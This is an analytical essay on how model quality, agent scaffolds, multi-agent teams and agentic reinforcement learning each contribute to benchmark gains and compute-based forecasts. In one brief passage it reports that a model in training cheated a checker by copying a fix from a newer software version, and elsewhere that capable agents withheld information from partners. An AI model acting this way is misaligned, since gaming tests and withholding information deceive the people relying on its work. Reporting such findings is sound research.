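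The choice of scaffolds matters just as much. Liu and Han, who also tested 45 SWE-bench problems, found that the model accounted for 96% of the variation. All three of their scaffolds worked reasonably well with every model, whereas the 45-problem row above includes pairings that often broke down. Leaderboards with open submissions also mix good and bad scaffolds. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) estimated a separate effect for each scaffold and each model on part of the SWE-bench leaderboard, and found that scaffold effects spanned 37.6 points and model effects 47.9. But the fit used 16 parameters to explain only 20 scores, and the teams with the best scaffolds may also have put more effort into everything else.

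Small samples can also create apparent scaffold effects. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that changing the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score on TAU-bench from 67% to 40%. The comparison used only 15 tasks, so the net difference was four tasks. If only four tasks changed outcome, the *p*-value would be 0.125.

The LOCA-Bench results are the strongest evidence that the scaffold matters. Codex was the best scaffold for all four models, so the result doesn't depend on one model being poorly matched to a scaffold. MiniMax M3 averaged 87% in Codex and no more than 24% in the other three scaffolds. The much weaker Qwen model scored 36% in Codex, higher than MiniMax in any other scaffold. In Codex, MiniMax even beat GPT-5.5, which scored 76%. OpenCode and Pi did well on other benchmarks, so they aren't simply bad scaffolds. The tasks require planning over a very long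 context, so the way Codex manages its history may explain the difference, but Zhang, Zhang and colleagues didn't test Codex's components separately.

LOCA-Bench is therefore a clear exception to the differences claim. It is also a reason for caution about the threshold claim, because anyone who had tested MiniMax in only the other three scaffolds might have concluded that the model was too weak for these tasks. On Terminal-Bench 4, by contrast, DeepSeek V4 Pro did poorly in all four scaffolds, solving between two and six of the 63 tasks.

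## Teams of agents compared with a single agent

Developers with a strong model and a good scaffold can also run several agents on the same task. A team is a kind of scaffold, because software controls how many copies of the model run and what each copy reads. Teams matter for the threshold claim because several agents might complete a task that one agent with the same model can't.

### Votes, coordinators and peers

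Most teams use one of three arrangements or a mixture of them:

- Independent agents with a vote. Each agent attempts the whole task alone, and the software submits the most common answer. Voting removes mistakes that only a few agents make, but not those that most of them share. Three agents cost about three times as much as one.
- A central coordinator. One agent divides up the task, gives each part to a worker and combines the results. The workers can search in parallel, and the coordinator can catch their mistakes. But a worker doesn't know anything that the coordinator forgets to pass on, and the coordinator spends tokens on writing instructions and reading reports.
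- Peers that exchange messages. The agents answer separately, read each other's answers and revise their own over several rounds. Agents that are right can correct the others, and agents that are wrong can mislead them.

Messages between peers quickly become expensive, as Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) shows in *PACE*, an audit of multi-agent experiments. If *K* agents talk for *T* rounds and each reads only the others' latest messages, the discussion uses as many tokens as

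*KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*r*

separate answers from a single agent. Here *r* is the share of tokens in an ordinary call that the model writes itself, with the prompt making up the rest. With five agents, two rounds and *r* = 0.5, the total is 20. A fair rival to this team is therefore a vote among 20 independent answers, not five.

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that when teams of agents built web applications, token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents, but total use kept rising as teams grew.

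### The 260-configuration study

*Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026) compared single agents with four kinds of team. The researchers first posted the paper in 2025 as *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. It covers 260 configurations, each with one model in one arrangement on one benchmark, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Every arrangement had the same prompts and tools, and the researchers also aimed to match compute.

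The independent agents in this study did not vote. The software simply joined their outputs together, so the study doesn't test voting.

| Arrangement | Average success | Turns per task | Coordination failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | – |
| Independent agents | 37.0% | 11.4 | 0% |
| Central coordinator | 46.3% | 27.7 | 1.8% |
| Peers | 47.7% | 26.1 | 3.2% |
| Coordinator plus peer messages | 45.2% | 44.3 | 12.4% |

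Coordination failures include misread messages and conflicts over who does what. On average, the teams that communicated did about as well as a single agent but took roughly four to six times as many turns. The averages hide large differences between tasks:

| Percentage correct | Single agent | Independent | Coordinator | Peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 35 | 55 | 63 | 61 |
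| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 32 | 21 | 32 | 35 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34 | 35 | 28 | 32 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing code) | 52 | 44 | 51 | 49 |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 57 | 17 | 28 | 33 |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 63 | 56 | 62 | 66 |

Financial questions are easy to divide among agents. One worker can read a company's official filings while another follows news about regulation, and neither has to wait for the other. But PlanCraft tasks are short sequences in which each step depends on the last. To make a wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the materials and crafts the item. In a team, a coordinator had one worker look up the recipe and another check the inventory, which every agent could already see. The messages between agents used up tokens they needed for planning.

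Most of the gain on Finance Agent doesn't seem to require communication. Independent agents, which exchanged no messages, gained about 20 of the 28 points that agents with a coordinator gained. On SWE-bench Verified, the arrangement of agents hardly mattered. In a two-way analysis of variance on the published scores, the model accounts for 78% of the variation and the arrangement for 2%.

In the study, independent teams failed 63% of tasks and single agents failed 53%, so the teams failed 1.2 times as often. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026), a post about an earlier version of the study, gave much larger figures, reporting that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and that a coordinator limits this to 4.4 times. But the paper defines these numbers as estimates, based on token use, of the extra work that coordination failures cause.

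### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues fitted a regression to all 260 configurations. In this regression, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236*P*

where *P* is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations above the average. The effect reaches zero at *P* = 0.17, which the researchers convert to a score of about 45%. Below that score more agents should help, and above it they should hurt.

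Sajjadi Mohammadabadi describes one way such a ceiling could arise. If, in each round of messages, 30% of the agents that are wrong switch to the right answer and 10% of those that are right switch to a wrong one, accuracy moves towards 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1) = 75%. A group that starts at 60% accuracy rises to 66% after one round, while a group that starts at 85% falls to 81%.

The statistical support for a threshold at 45% is weaker than the paper suggests. Configurations on the same benchmark aren't independent, and once the paper's analysis allows for this, the term that represents the ceiling is no longer significant (*p* = 0.105). The paper still calls the ceiling its most robust finding, because the single-agent score stays significant (*p* = 0.004). But the coefficient on that score is positive, which only means that teams tend to do well where single agents do well.

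In the paper's best-known result, the threshold correctly predicted whether teams would help in 15 of 16 cases (94%), where each case is one model on SWE-bench Verified or Terminal-Bench. The published scores reproduce the 94% if teams count as helping whenever the best of the four teams beats the single agent. The exception is GPT-5, which solved 65% of SWE-bench Verified alone and 70% as a team of peers.

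This test is fairly easy for the threshold to pass. Each score comes from only 20 tasks, so even if all five arrangements were equally good, the best of four teams would usually beat the single agent by luck. A single agent that gets lucky is also more likely to score above 45% and to outscore its teams. If we compare the single agent with the average team instead, the threshold correctly predicts the result in 13 of the 16 cases. The two benchmarks were also among the six in the regression, so the test isn't fully independent.

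Some results contradict the 45% threshold. On Finance Agent, OpenAI's models averaged 46.5% alone and 79% with a coordinator. How well a task divides into subtasks seems to matter more than whether the single agent scores above the threshold.

The threshold also refers to a score on a particular task, not to a level of model ability. The researchers later tested three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus:

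| Percentage correct | Single agent | Best team |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45 | 48 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 36 | 50 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 34 | 48 |

A better model may no longer need a team for tasks it has mastered but still benefit from one on harder tasks. The journal version of the paper presents the threshold as a practical rule for choosing an arrangement, not a universal principle. Kim and Liu even argued that smarter models increase the need for teams, provided the arrangement suits the task.

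### Anthropic's research system

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reports a much larger gain from using a team. A central lead agent plans the research and starts several sub-agents that search in parallel, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents*. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as the sub-agents, the team beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research tests. This is a relative gain, so it could be a rise from 40% to 76% or from 10% to 19%.

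One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team of agents divided the work and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed. The account persuaded Willison (2025), who had been sceptical of such teams.

Anthropic says teams "work mainly because they help spend enough tokens to solve the problem". On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. Token use, the number of tool calls and the choice of model together explained 95%. *Multi-Agent Systems Scale Research via Parallel Agents*, a summary of Anthropic's account, reports that a team uses about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and a single agent about four times as many. A team therefore uses nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent. Upgrading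 the model still improved performance more than doubling the token budget did.

The 80% figure comes from a different test, so it doesn't measure how much of the team's lead came from tokens. A correlation between tokens and success also doesn't show how well a single agent would do with four times the budget.

Small token budgets may also explain why Kim and colleagues, by contrast, found no gain from a coordinator on web research. Their agents used an average of only 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. A team sharing so few tokens has little left for research after its members read each other's messages.

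### Coordination or extra compute?

A team can win because its agents work well together or because it simply uses more inference compute, which a forecast based on training compute doesn't count. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi separates the two. Let *f*(*B*) be the best score that agents can reach with the team's budget *B* if they never communicate. Then

team − single = [team − *f*(*B*)] + [*f*(*B*) − single]

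The first bracket is the effect of coordination and the second is the effect of compute. Anthropic's 90.2% combines the two.

In an experiment by Choi and colleagues, which the audit reanalyses, a single attempt scored 67.0% on average over 14 pairs of models and benchmarks, and a debate among five agents scored 71.5%. A vote among the same five agents' first answers, before any discussion, scored 74.7%. The discussion used more tokens and lowered the score by about 3 points.

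The audit found 123 comparisons across nine studies in which a team of agents beat one attempt by a single agent. In 53 of them, the team's lead disappeared when the single agent could also sample several answers. On average, teams scored 4.2 points lower than single agents that sampled repeatedly or had the same budget as the team.

A team and a single agent can rarely be given exactly the same compute, but knowing which used more can be enough to interpret the result. If a single agent uses no more compute than a team and does at least as well, coordination hasn't helped. If the team wins, the result supports coordination only when the single agent used at least as much compute. The paper on the 260 configurations variously describes them as matched on iterations and on reasoning tokens, but also gives the teams' token budgets as 1.6 to 6.2 times the single agent's. If the teams did use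 more, their losses on PlanCraft are stronger evidence against coordination, while part of their gain on Finance Agent could come from the extra compute.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) controlled the budget more directly by giving single agents and five kinds of team the same limit on thinking tokens, which a model uses for intermediate reasoning. The questions required combining several facts. With 500 tokens, single agents averaged 39.0% and the best kind of team averaged 38.0%. Teams did better with 100 tokens, but Tran and Kiela discount this result because 100 tokens are too few for useful reasoning. The shared limit didn't guarantee equal token use, since Gemini models working alone tended to stop thinking well before they reached it.

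Their theoretical argument is that a message can't contain more information about the answer than the context it was written from. So if a single agent has everything it needs and uses it perfectly, splitting the work can only lose information. But real models use very long contexts poorly, so a team may do better when there is too much to read. The argument also doesn't cover workers that bring in new information from the web, as Anthropic's do.

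Current models may simply be bad at teamwork. Two coding models working together did worse than one alone, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026). In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, agents running OpenAI's o3 reached only 17% of the best possible joint result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Several capable models withheld information from their partners though they gained nothing by it. Small incentives to share improved their results, so some of the losses may be avoidable.

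### Teams of thousands

In 2026, AI companies also reported successes with much larger teams. OpenAI announced in September that 10,000 of its agents had solved one of the hardest problems in mathematics in 88 hours. Mathematicians outside the company had not yet reviewed the paper, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026). If every agent ran the whole time, they worked for 880,000 hours in total, which would take one agent about 100 years. Using so many agents clearly saved time, even if coordinating them added work.

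Coordination may not have been necessary, since only one of many separate attempts has to succeed if the results can be checked reliably. If each of 10,000 independent agents had a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, at least one would succeed about 63% of the time. A fair test would give 10,000 agents the same number of tokens but no way to communicate.

Dozens of Anthropic's agents wrote the first complete computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which the company published in September. In November, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reported that 1,000 agents with a shared database had reproduced it. A long formal proof suits a team because it divides into many smaller results that a computer can check separately. But the second project used a different model as well as more agents, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of team size.

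No one seems to have run a single agent on the same budget for comparison with either result. Naam doubts that swarms of agents will increase AI capabilities dramatically (*Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, 2026). These projects can't settle the question, because they don't separate the effect of coordination from the effect of the number of attempts.

They also relied on very strong models. The best evidence on whether a team can make up for a weak model comes from the SWE-bench Verified runs by Kim and colleagues. GPT-5 nano solved 5% of the problems alone and 35% in a team, whether the team had a coordinator or worked as peers. The full GPT-5 solved 65% alone. Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from 15% alone to 40% in its best team, while Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 70% alone. These figures are rough because there were only 20 problems, but small teams seem to have closed about half of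 the gap to a much stronger model.

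## Models trained inside their scaffolds

Most comparisons of models and scaffolds hold one fixed and change the other. But developers now train models inside scaffolds, so a new model may already have learned to do things that scaffolds used to do for earlier models. This complicates the growth claim, which is that scores are rising because models are getting better.

Agents improved noticeably around the end of 2025. Lukasz Kaiser, who co-invented the Transformer design behind current language models, said the cause was hard to pin down because the scaffold, the post-training and the pretrained models had all changed (quoted in McAteer, 2026, *The Evolution of the Agent Harness*).

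### What a model upgrade contains

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese electronics company, describes the stages behind two models, the larger Pro and the smaller Flash:

1. Pretraining. Pro learned from 30 trillion tokens of text, images and audio, and Flash from 48 trillion.
2. Mid-training. Both models trained on a mixture that included many recorded agent runs.
3. Supervised fine-tuning. In a short stage, the models learned to imitate selected examples.
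4. Reinforcement learning. The models attempted tasks as agents and learned from the results.

The last stage alone raised Pro's score on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, from 58.4% to 72.6%, and Flash's from 48.7% to 65.7%. These are gains of 0.64 and 0.70 logits, almost as much as GPT-4o gained when Agentless replaced SWE-agent.

After reinforcement learning, Flash also scored higher than Pro did before reinforcement learning. By a common rule of thumb, pretraining takes six FLOP per token for each parameter the model uses on that token. By this rule, Flash's pretraining took about 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and Pro's about 7.6 × 10²⁴. Reinforcement learning therefore more than made up for Flash's smaller pretraining run, which used a little over half as much compute as Pro's.

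Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on this stage for Pro and $0.9 million for Flash. Pro's pretraining would have cost roughly $10 million, about four times as much as this stage, if it ran on chips like Nvidia's H100 at $2 an hour and 40% of their peak speed.

The 2023 tests couldn't show whether GPT-4 lacked raw ability or just training as an agent. A comparison of Xiaomi's scores for the same pretrained network before and after agentic reinforcement learning is close to the experiment that would have settled this. It probably understates the value of agent training, because both models had already been trained on many agent runs during mid-training.

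### Reinforcement learning on agentic tasks

Agentic reinforcement learning repeats a cycle:

1. Attempts. The training software gives the model a task, such as a bug to fix, and runs it in a scaffold several times. Xiaomi used 16 attempts per task.
2. Recording. The software stores the tokens that the model wrote and marks them off from the text that came from tools or the scaffold.
3. Scoring. A checker, often a test suite, gives each attempt a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure.
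4. Comparison. The software subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward. The result is the attempt's advantage.
5. Update. The software adjusts the weights to make the model more likely to write what it wrote in attempts with a positive advantage, and less likely to write what it wrote in the others. The updated model then makes the next attempts.

If four of 16 attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure −0.25. In symbols, the update changes the weights in the direction that increases

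Σᵢ *A*ᵢ log π(*o*ᵢ | *c*ᵢ)

where *A*ᵢ is the advantage of attempt *i*, *o*ᵢ is what the model wrote in it, and *c*ᵢ is the context it was responding to.

If attempts in which the model reruns the tests succeed more often, the model will learn to rerun them, even though it isn't rewarded directly for checking its work. It can learn to plan, retry failed steps and keep track of a long task in the same way, even if a scaffold once had to prompt it to do so. McAteer expects models to keep taking over their scaffolds' functions like this, while engineers delete the parts that models no longer need.

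The scaffold also affects what the model can learn. If a group of attempts at a task all fail or all succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, a group of 16 has mixed results with probability 1 − *p*¹⁶ − (1 − *p*)¹⁶. This is about 15% when *p* is 1% and 81% when *p* is 10%. A scaffold that raises a model's success rate from 1% to 10% therefore gives it more than five times as many groups to learn from.

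A faulty checker can reward a model for cheating during training. In Xiaomi's early experiments, the model sometimes installed a newer version of the software it was supposed to repair and copied the fix from there. Xiaomi removed leaked fixes like this from the training tasks and gave no reward for confirmed cheating. In the final run, confirmed cheating stayed below 2% of attempts.

### The same training in four scaffolds

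The scaffold can greatly affect how much a model seems to gain from training. *Polar* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained four copies of Qwen3.5-4B on the same 293 programming tasks, each copy in a different scaffold, and then tested each copy on SWE-bench Verified in the scaffold it had trained in. The software used for training intercepts the messages between scaffold and model, so it can train a model inside a product such as Claude Code without altering the product.

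| Scaffold | Before training (%) | After training (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 3.8 | 26.4 | 22.6 |
| Claude Code | 29.8 | 34.6 | 4.8 |
| Qwen Code | 34.6 | 35.2 | 0.6 |
| Pi | 34.2 | 40.4 | 6.2 |

The gain in Qwen Code is small enough to be due to chance. The model was already familiar with that scaffold, since Alibaba makes both. Xu and colleagues think the model started so badly in Codex because it was unfamiliar with Codex's tools. Most of the 22.6-point gain in Codex probably came from learning to use the scaffold, because the same training tasks added far less in Qwen Code.

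After training, the model scored seven times as high in Codex but barely improved in Qwen Code. Someone who tested it in only one of these scaffolds would have taken that change as the model's gain, since only the weights had changed. The training also narrowed the gap between the best and worst scaffolds from 30.8 points to 14.0. This may be one reason good scaffolds now often score about the same with recent models, whose developers have had time to train them on popular tools.

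Xu and colleagues trained one copy of the model in each scaffold and reported no tests of the copies in each other's scaffolds, so their results can't show how much of the learning would carry over to other scaffolds. Xiaomi trained a model in four small scaffolds, then tested it in Codex, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent, which it had not used in that training. The average DeepSWE score in these three rose from about 50% to 66%, which means that much of what the model learned carried over.

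A more controlled experiment showed almost no gain. In *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on recorded attempts from four scaffolds. Its average score in those scaffolds rose by less than 0.8 points, compared with a gap of 7.1 points between the best and worst scaffolds. Its score did not rise significantly in a fifth, unfamiliar scaffold.

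But this model solved only about 6% of the problems, and the main experiment used a fixed set of 5,543 old attempts. A single update in Xiaomi's main run used about 25,000, nearly all of them recent. This difference in scale probably explains much of the disagreement. Still, Le and colleagues' result suggests that a little training in several scaffolds doesn't make a weak model independent of them.

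### Distilling a scaffold into a model

Reinforcement learning moves behaviour into the weights by trial and error. *Harness-Zero* does this deliberately through distillation, which means training a model to imitate another system's output. Its tasks were editing spreadsheets, operating simulated apps, and working out which chemicals could react to make a given product.

For each kind, an automated process first developed a specialised scaffold. The researchers turned that scaffold's rules into guidance for a reviewer, GPT-5.6 Sol. The reviewer monitored a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, as it worked in a scaffold with only a shell, and replaced steps that went against the guidance. The researchers then fine-tuned the small model on the corrected runs and removed the reviewer and the guidance.

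| Percentage solved | Spreadsheets | Apps | Chemistry | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, bare scaffold | 31.0 | 26.8 | 12.0 | 23.3 |
| Original model, specialised scaffold | 39.0 | 48.2 | 38.0 | 41.7 |
| Distilled model, bare scaffold | 44.0 | 58.9 | 30.0 | 44.3 |

On average, the distilled model did slightly better in a bare scaffold than the original did in the specialised one. It also used 27% to 87% fewer input tokens, because its input no longer included the scaffold's instructions at every step.

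The researchers then looked for 28 behaviours on tasks where the original model had shown them only with the specialised scaffold. The distilled model showed them 82.3% of the time on average. It reopened the saved workbook to check it on all 17 relevant tasks. It avoided repeating failed calls, as AutoGPT did when it got stuck, on 22 of 31 tasks, but fetched every page of a long list on only 21 of 53.

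The exception was chemistry, where the specialised scaffold still did better than the distilled model. That scaffold contained facts about reactions and working code for validating molecules, and 500 training runs may be too few to teach a small model all of this.

Learning from GPT-5.6 Sol, the much stronger model that corrected it, does not by itself explain the small model's gain on the chemistry tasks. Training on GPT-5.6 Sol's own runs left the small model at 12%, and training on runs that GPT-5.6 Sol had reviewed without the scaffold's guidance gave 11%. On the apps, the small model reached 50.0% by training on its own successful attempts, with no reviewer or guidance, so practice alone may account for about 23 of the 32 points it gained there. The apps figures are rough because the test has only 56 scenarios.

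The researchers also gave the specialised chemistry scaffold to four other models without training them. The scaffold either ran as ordinary code or guided each model as it reviewed its own steps.

| Percentage solved | Bare scaffold | Specialised scaffold, as code | Specialised scaffold, through a reviewer | Reviewer's lead over code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50 | 66 | 67 | +1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 31 | 56 | 60 | +4 |
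| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33 | 58 | 57 | −1 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 16 | 48 | 36 | −12 |

The last column compares two ways of delivering the same help, so its positive values for the stronger models and negative values for the weaker ones don't show that scaffolds help only strong models. As code, the scaffold added 16 points for the strongest model and 32 for the weakest. The weakest model's value is negative because it was a poor reviewer. It replaced 66% of the steps it reviewed, and without the guidance its reviews lowered the score from 16% to 12%.

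On this benchmark, scaffold gains shrank as models improved, both in points and in logits (from 1.58 for the weakest model to 0.66 for the strongest). But the researchers had developed the scaffold with a small model, so it may suit weak models best.

### Changing the weights and the scaffold together

In *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model*, Tang, Tao and colleagues (2026) also let the scaffold change during reinforcement learning. They started with Qwen3.5-9B in mini-SWE-agent. One stronger model read Qwen's attempts and wrote hints for individual tasks. Another, GPT-5.6 Sol, proposed new tools and automatic reminders. The researchers kept a proposal if it raised either the success rate or the share of attempts that Qwen could learn from, without lowering the other. For the final tests, they removed the hints but kept the tools and reminders.

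| Percentage solved | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | SWE-Bench Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, bare scaffold | 42.2 | 19.3 | 31.8 | 31.1 |
| Trained in the bare scaffold | 47.8 | 24.7 | 33.3 | 35.3 |
| Trained in OpenHands | 51.4 | 33.3 | 32.3 | 39.0 |
| Trained with hints in a scaffold improved beforehand | 55.2 | 33.0 | 37.0 | 41.7 |
| Trained with hints while the scaffold changed | 57.6 | 37.3 | 39.7 | 44.9 |

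Changing both the model and its scaffold raised scores by an average of 9.6 points more than training the model in a fixed bare scaffold, even though the bare-scaffold version made twice as many training attempts. Hints account for some of this difference. A model trained with hints in the bare scaffold averaged 38.3% when tested without them, 3 points more than a model trained without hints, so the weights had retained their benefit.

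The work done by the tools and reminders did not move into the model in the same way. Removing them from the finished agent lowered its score by 4.7 to 7.7 points, depending on the benchmark. In one case, work moved from the model to the scaffold. Late in training, the model ran fewer tests before submitting a patch, despite reminders, so GPT-5.6 Sol changed the tool that prepares the patch to run the relevant tests automatically.

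The experiment also shows how arbitrary the division of credit can be. The next table gives average scores for two models trained with hints.

| Percentage solved | Bare scaffold | Final scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Trained in the bare scaffold | 38.3 | 41.5 |
| Trained while the scaffold changed | 39.1 | 44.9 |

Changing both the weights and the scaffold (top left to bottom right) adds 6.6 points. If we change the weights first, they contribute 0.9 points and the scaffold 5.7. If we change the scaffold first, it contributes 3.2 points and the weights 3.4. The weights' share of the gain is therefore either 13% or about half, depending on the order, and we have no basis in the data for preferring either order.

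Improving the model and scaffold together may help mainly by finding a good scaffold. When the researchers trained a fresh copy of the model with the final scaffold fixed from the start, it averaged 44.7%, almost the same as the original. These results come from one small model and one training run per version, and a larger model might not need the new tools.

### What moves into the weights and what stays outside

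*Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (Tian, Hu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a model can absorb a scaffold gain into its weights if the gain comes from changing what the model writes, but not if it comes from changing what the model sees. This rule is easier to test than the distinction between compensating and structural parts, because we can tell from a part's design whether it changes what the model writes or what it sees.

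One test of the rule used travel planning, where scores run from 0 to 1. An improved scaffold raised Qwen3.5-9B from 0.32 to 0.44, mostly by stopping it from looping. Fine-tuning the model on the resulting runs gave 0.45 in the original scaffold, and adding the improved scaffold back made no difference. With the smaller Qwen3.5-4B, either change alone raised the score from 0.16 to about 0.29, and both together raised it to 0.38, so the improved scaffold still helped after fine-tuning. On a web-browsing benchmark, the better scaffold worked by showing the model two pages of history instead of one. Fine-tuning on those runs brought no gain, as the rule predicts.

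Even rules written in words may stay outside the model's weights, because memorising a rule earns little extra reward in training if the model can always look it up. In *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* (2026), the model could read the scaffold's rules throughout reinforcement learning, and the knowledge in them stayed in the scaffold.

Searching for a better scaffold sometimes helps only after the model itself has improved. *WHALE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared training the weights of small Qwen models with an automated search for a better scaffold. On questions that required looking up facts, the scaffold search alone matched the best result from training. On mathematics, this kind of search achieved almost nothing until a small amount of training had improved the model.

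### Faster progress and the growth claim

The leading developers publish much less about their training than Xiaomi does, so the evidence about their models is indirect. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of progress by fitting curves to earlier results and checking how well they predicted later ones. On three of the measures, including METR's time horizons, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

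Heavier reinforcement learning, more inference compute and written reasoning all arrived within a few months of each other, so Epoch AI can't say which caused the acceleration. None of them requires a larger pretraining run, but the analysis doesn't track pretraining compute, so larger runs may also have contributed.

The pattern across subjects suggests that reinforcement learning caused the speed-up. Progress sped up on the three measures that concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. It did not speed up on the fourth, WeirdML, which gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning hasn't targeted. Better pretraining alone should have helped on WeirdML too. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

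The growth claim still holds, because a model keeps what it has learned when it runs in an old scaffold. That is how agents with only a shell could improve so much on SWE-bench. But some of the growth that we credit to models began as scaffold design. If a company released the distilled model from *Harness-Zero* as an upgrade, anyone comparing models in the bare scaffold would credit all 21 points to the model, although much of the gain in chemistry depended on guidance from a scaffold.

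That upgrade also required no new pretraining, so a forecaster who tracked only pretraining compute would have missed it. Total training compute is a better guide because it includes reinforcement learning, which can account for a substantial share of the total. But the same compute will produce more progress on work that a computer can check than on other work, and a computer may be unable to check much of what a transformative AI would have to do.

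## What a scaffold is worth in training compute, and what that does to a forecast

A forecast based on training compute has no term for the scaffold, but a forecaster can add one by estimating how much extra training compute would improve performance as much as the scaffold does. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) called this the compute-equivalent gain in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, and estimated it for a range of techniques, including one agent scaffold.

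### Measuring the gain

Suppose developers train a model as efficiently as they can with compute *C*, then add a technique that raises its score on a benchmark. If a model without the technique would need training compute *C*′ to reach the higher score, the technique's compute-equivalent gain is *C*′/*C*. A gain of 5 means the technique raises the score on that benchmark as much as training with five times the compute would.

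Davidson and colleagues used published results and ran no experiments. They searched papers for cases where a smaller model with the technique beat a larger model without it. For example, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model that can use a calculator, a search engine and three other tools, beat GPT-3 on mathematical and factual questions. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain was at least 20. Where a paper gave scores for three or more sizes of model, the team could instead fit a curve of score against compute and read off *C*′.

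Most of the techniques had gains above 5, and many above 20. Fine-tuning a model to use them typically took less than 1% of the original training compute.

These estimates are probably too high. When several pairs of models gave different gains on a benchmark, the team normally kept the highest, and the original papers may have mostly used benchmarks that suited their technique. Some of the larger models were also undertrained for their size, which made them easier to beat. Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step, gave a gain of about 9 on several benchmarks with Google's PaLM models, the largest of which was undertrained. With newer models, the gain was only 1.2 to 2.0 on seven of eight benchmarks, although these benchmarks also involved less mathematics. On the eighth, the larger model scored lower than the smaller one, so the estimate was meaningless.

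### The 2023 figures for scaffolds

LATS (Language Agent Tree Search) was the only agent scaffold with a numerical estimate. At each step the model proposes several actions, tries them, rates the results and continues from the most promising one. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, GPT-3.5 in LATS beat GPT-4 with a simple prompt. OpenAI has not published the training compute for either model, but common estimates are 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for GPT-3.5 and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4. Davidson and colleagues therefore estimated that LATS was worth more than a tenfold increase in training compute.

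LATS also used about 80 times as much inference compute as a single answer. It explored five options at each of up to eight levels and called the model twice for each option.

The other estimate, for questions that require combining facts (HotpotQA), was about 400. With plain prompting, GPT-4 scored 15 points higher than GPT-3.5, so the team assumed that every tenfold increase in training compute adds 15 points. LATS scored 71 and ReAct scored 32, and the 39-point difference gives a gain of 10^(39/15) ≈ 400. The team called this very uncertain because the 15-point figure comes from only two models. If a tenfold increase added 20 points, the gain would fall to about 90.

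This calculation can't be done for most agent scaffolds. A model without a browser can't visit a website however long its developers train it, so no value of *C*′ exists. Davidson and colleagues suggested comparing one agent scaffold with another instead. The gain then depends on which scaffold is the baseline, and a scaffold with a gain of 10 over a bare prompt may have a very small gain over a good ReAct loop.

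### Why gains on narrow benchmarks don't multiply

Davidson and colleagues expected the gain from combining techniques to be much lower than the product of their individual gains, but had too little data to measure it. If they are right, an agent that uses one technique with a gain of 10 and another with a gain of 20 would have a combined gain much lower than 200.

Techniques can overlap by correcting the same mistakes, and their combined effect can be uneven. For example, DeepMind added six changes, one after another, to a one-billion-parameter model in AlphaCode, its system for programming contests. The share of problems solved went from 6.7% to 6.6%, 7.7%, 6.8%, 10.6%, 12.4% and 12.2%. Two of the changes account for nearly all the improvement, and three slightly lowered the score, perhaps by chance. All six together had a gain of about 6.

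Gains can also apply to different parts of a job. Toolformer had a gain of more than 20 on some questions but none on translation, even though it could call a translation program. Suppose a job has several parts, and part *i* needs training compute *C*ᵢ from a bare model and has a gain of *g*ᵢ from the scaffold. One model that does the whole job then needs

max(*C*ᵢ/*g*ᵢ).

If all parts of a job are equally demanding, the gain for the whole job is the smallest of the gains on its parts. A scaffold that is worth a 20-fold increase in training compute on arithmetic but no increase on translation is worth no increase on a job that needs both. Transformative AI would have to do many kinds of work, so an average gain across benchmarks could greatly overstate how much a scaffold reduces the training compute needed to reach it.

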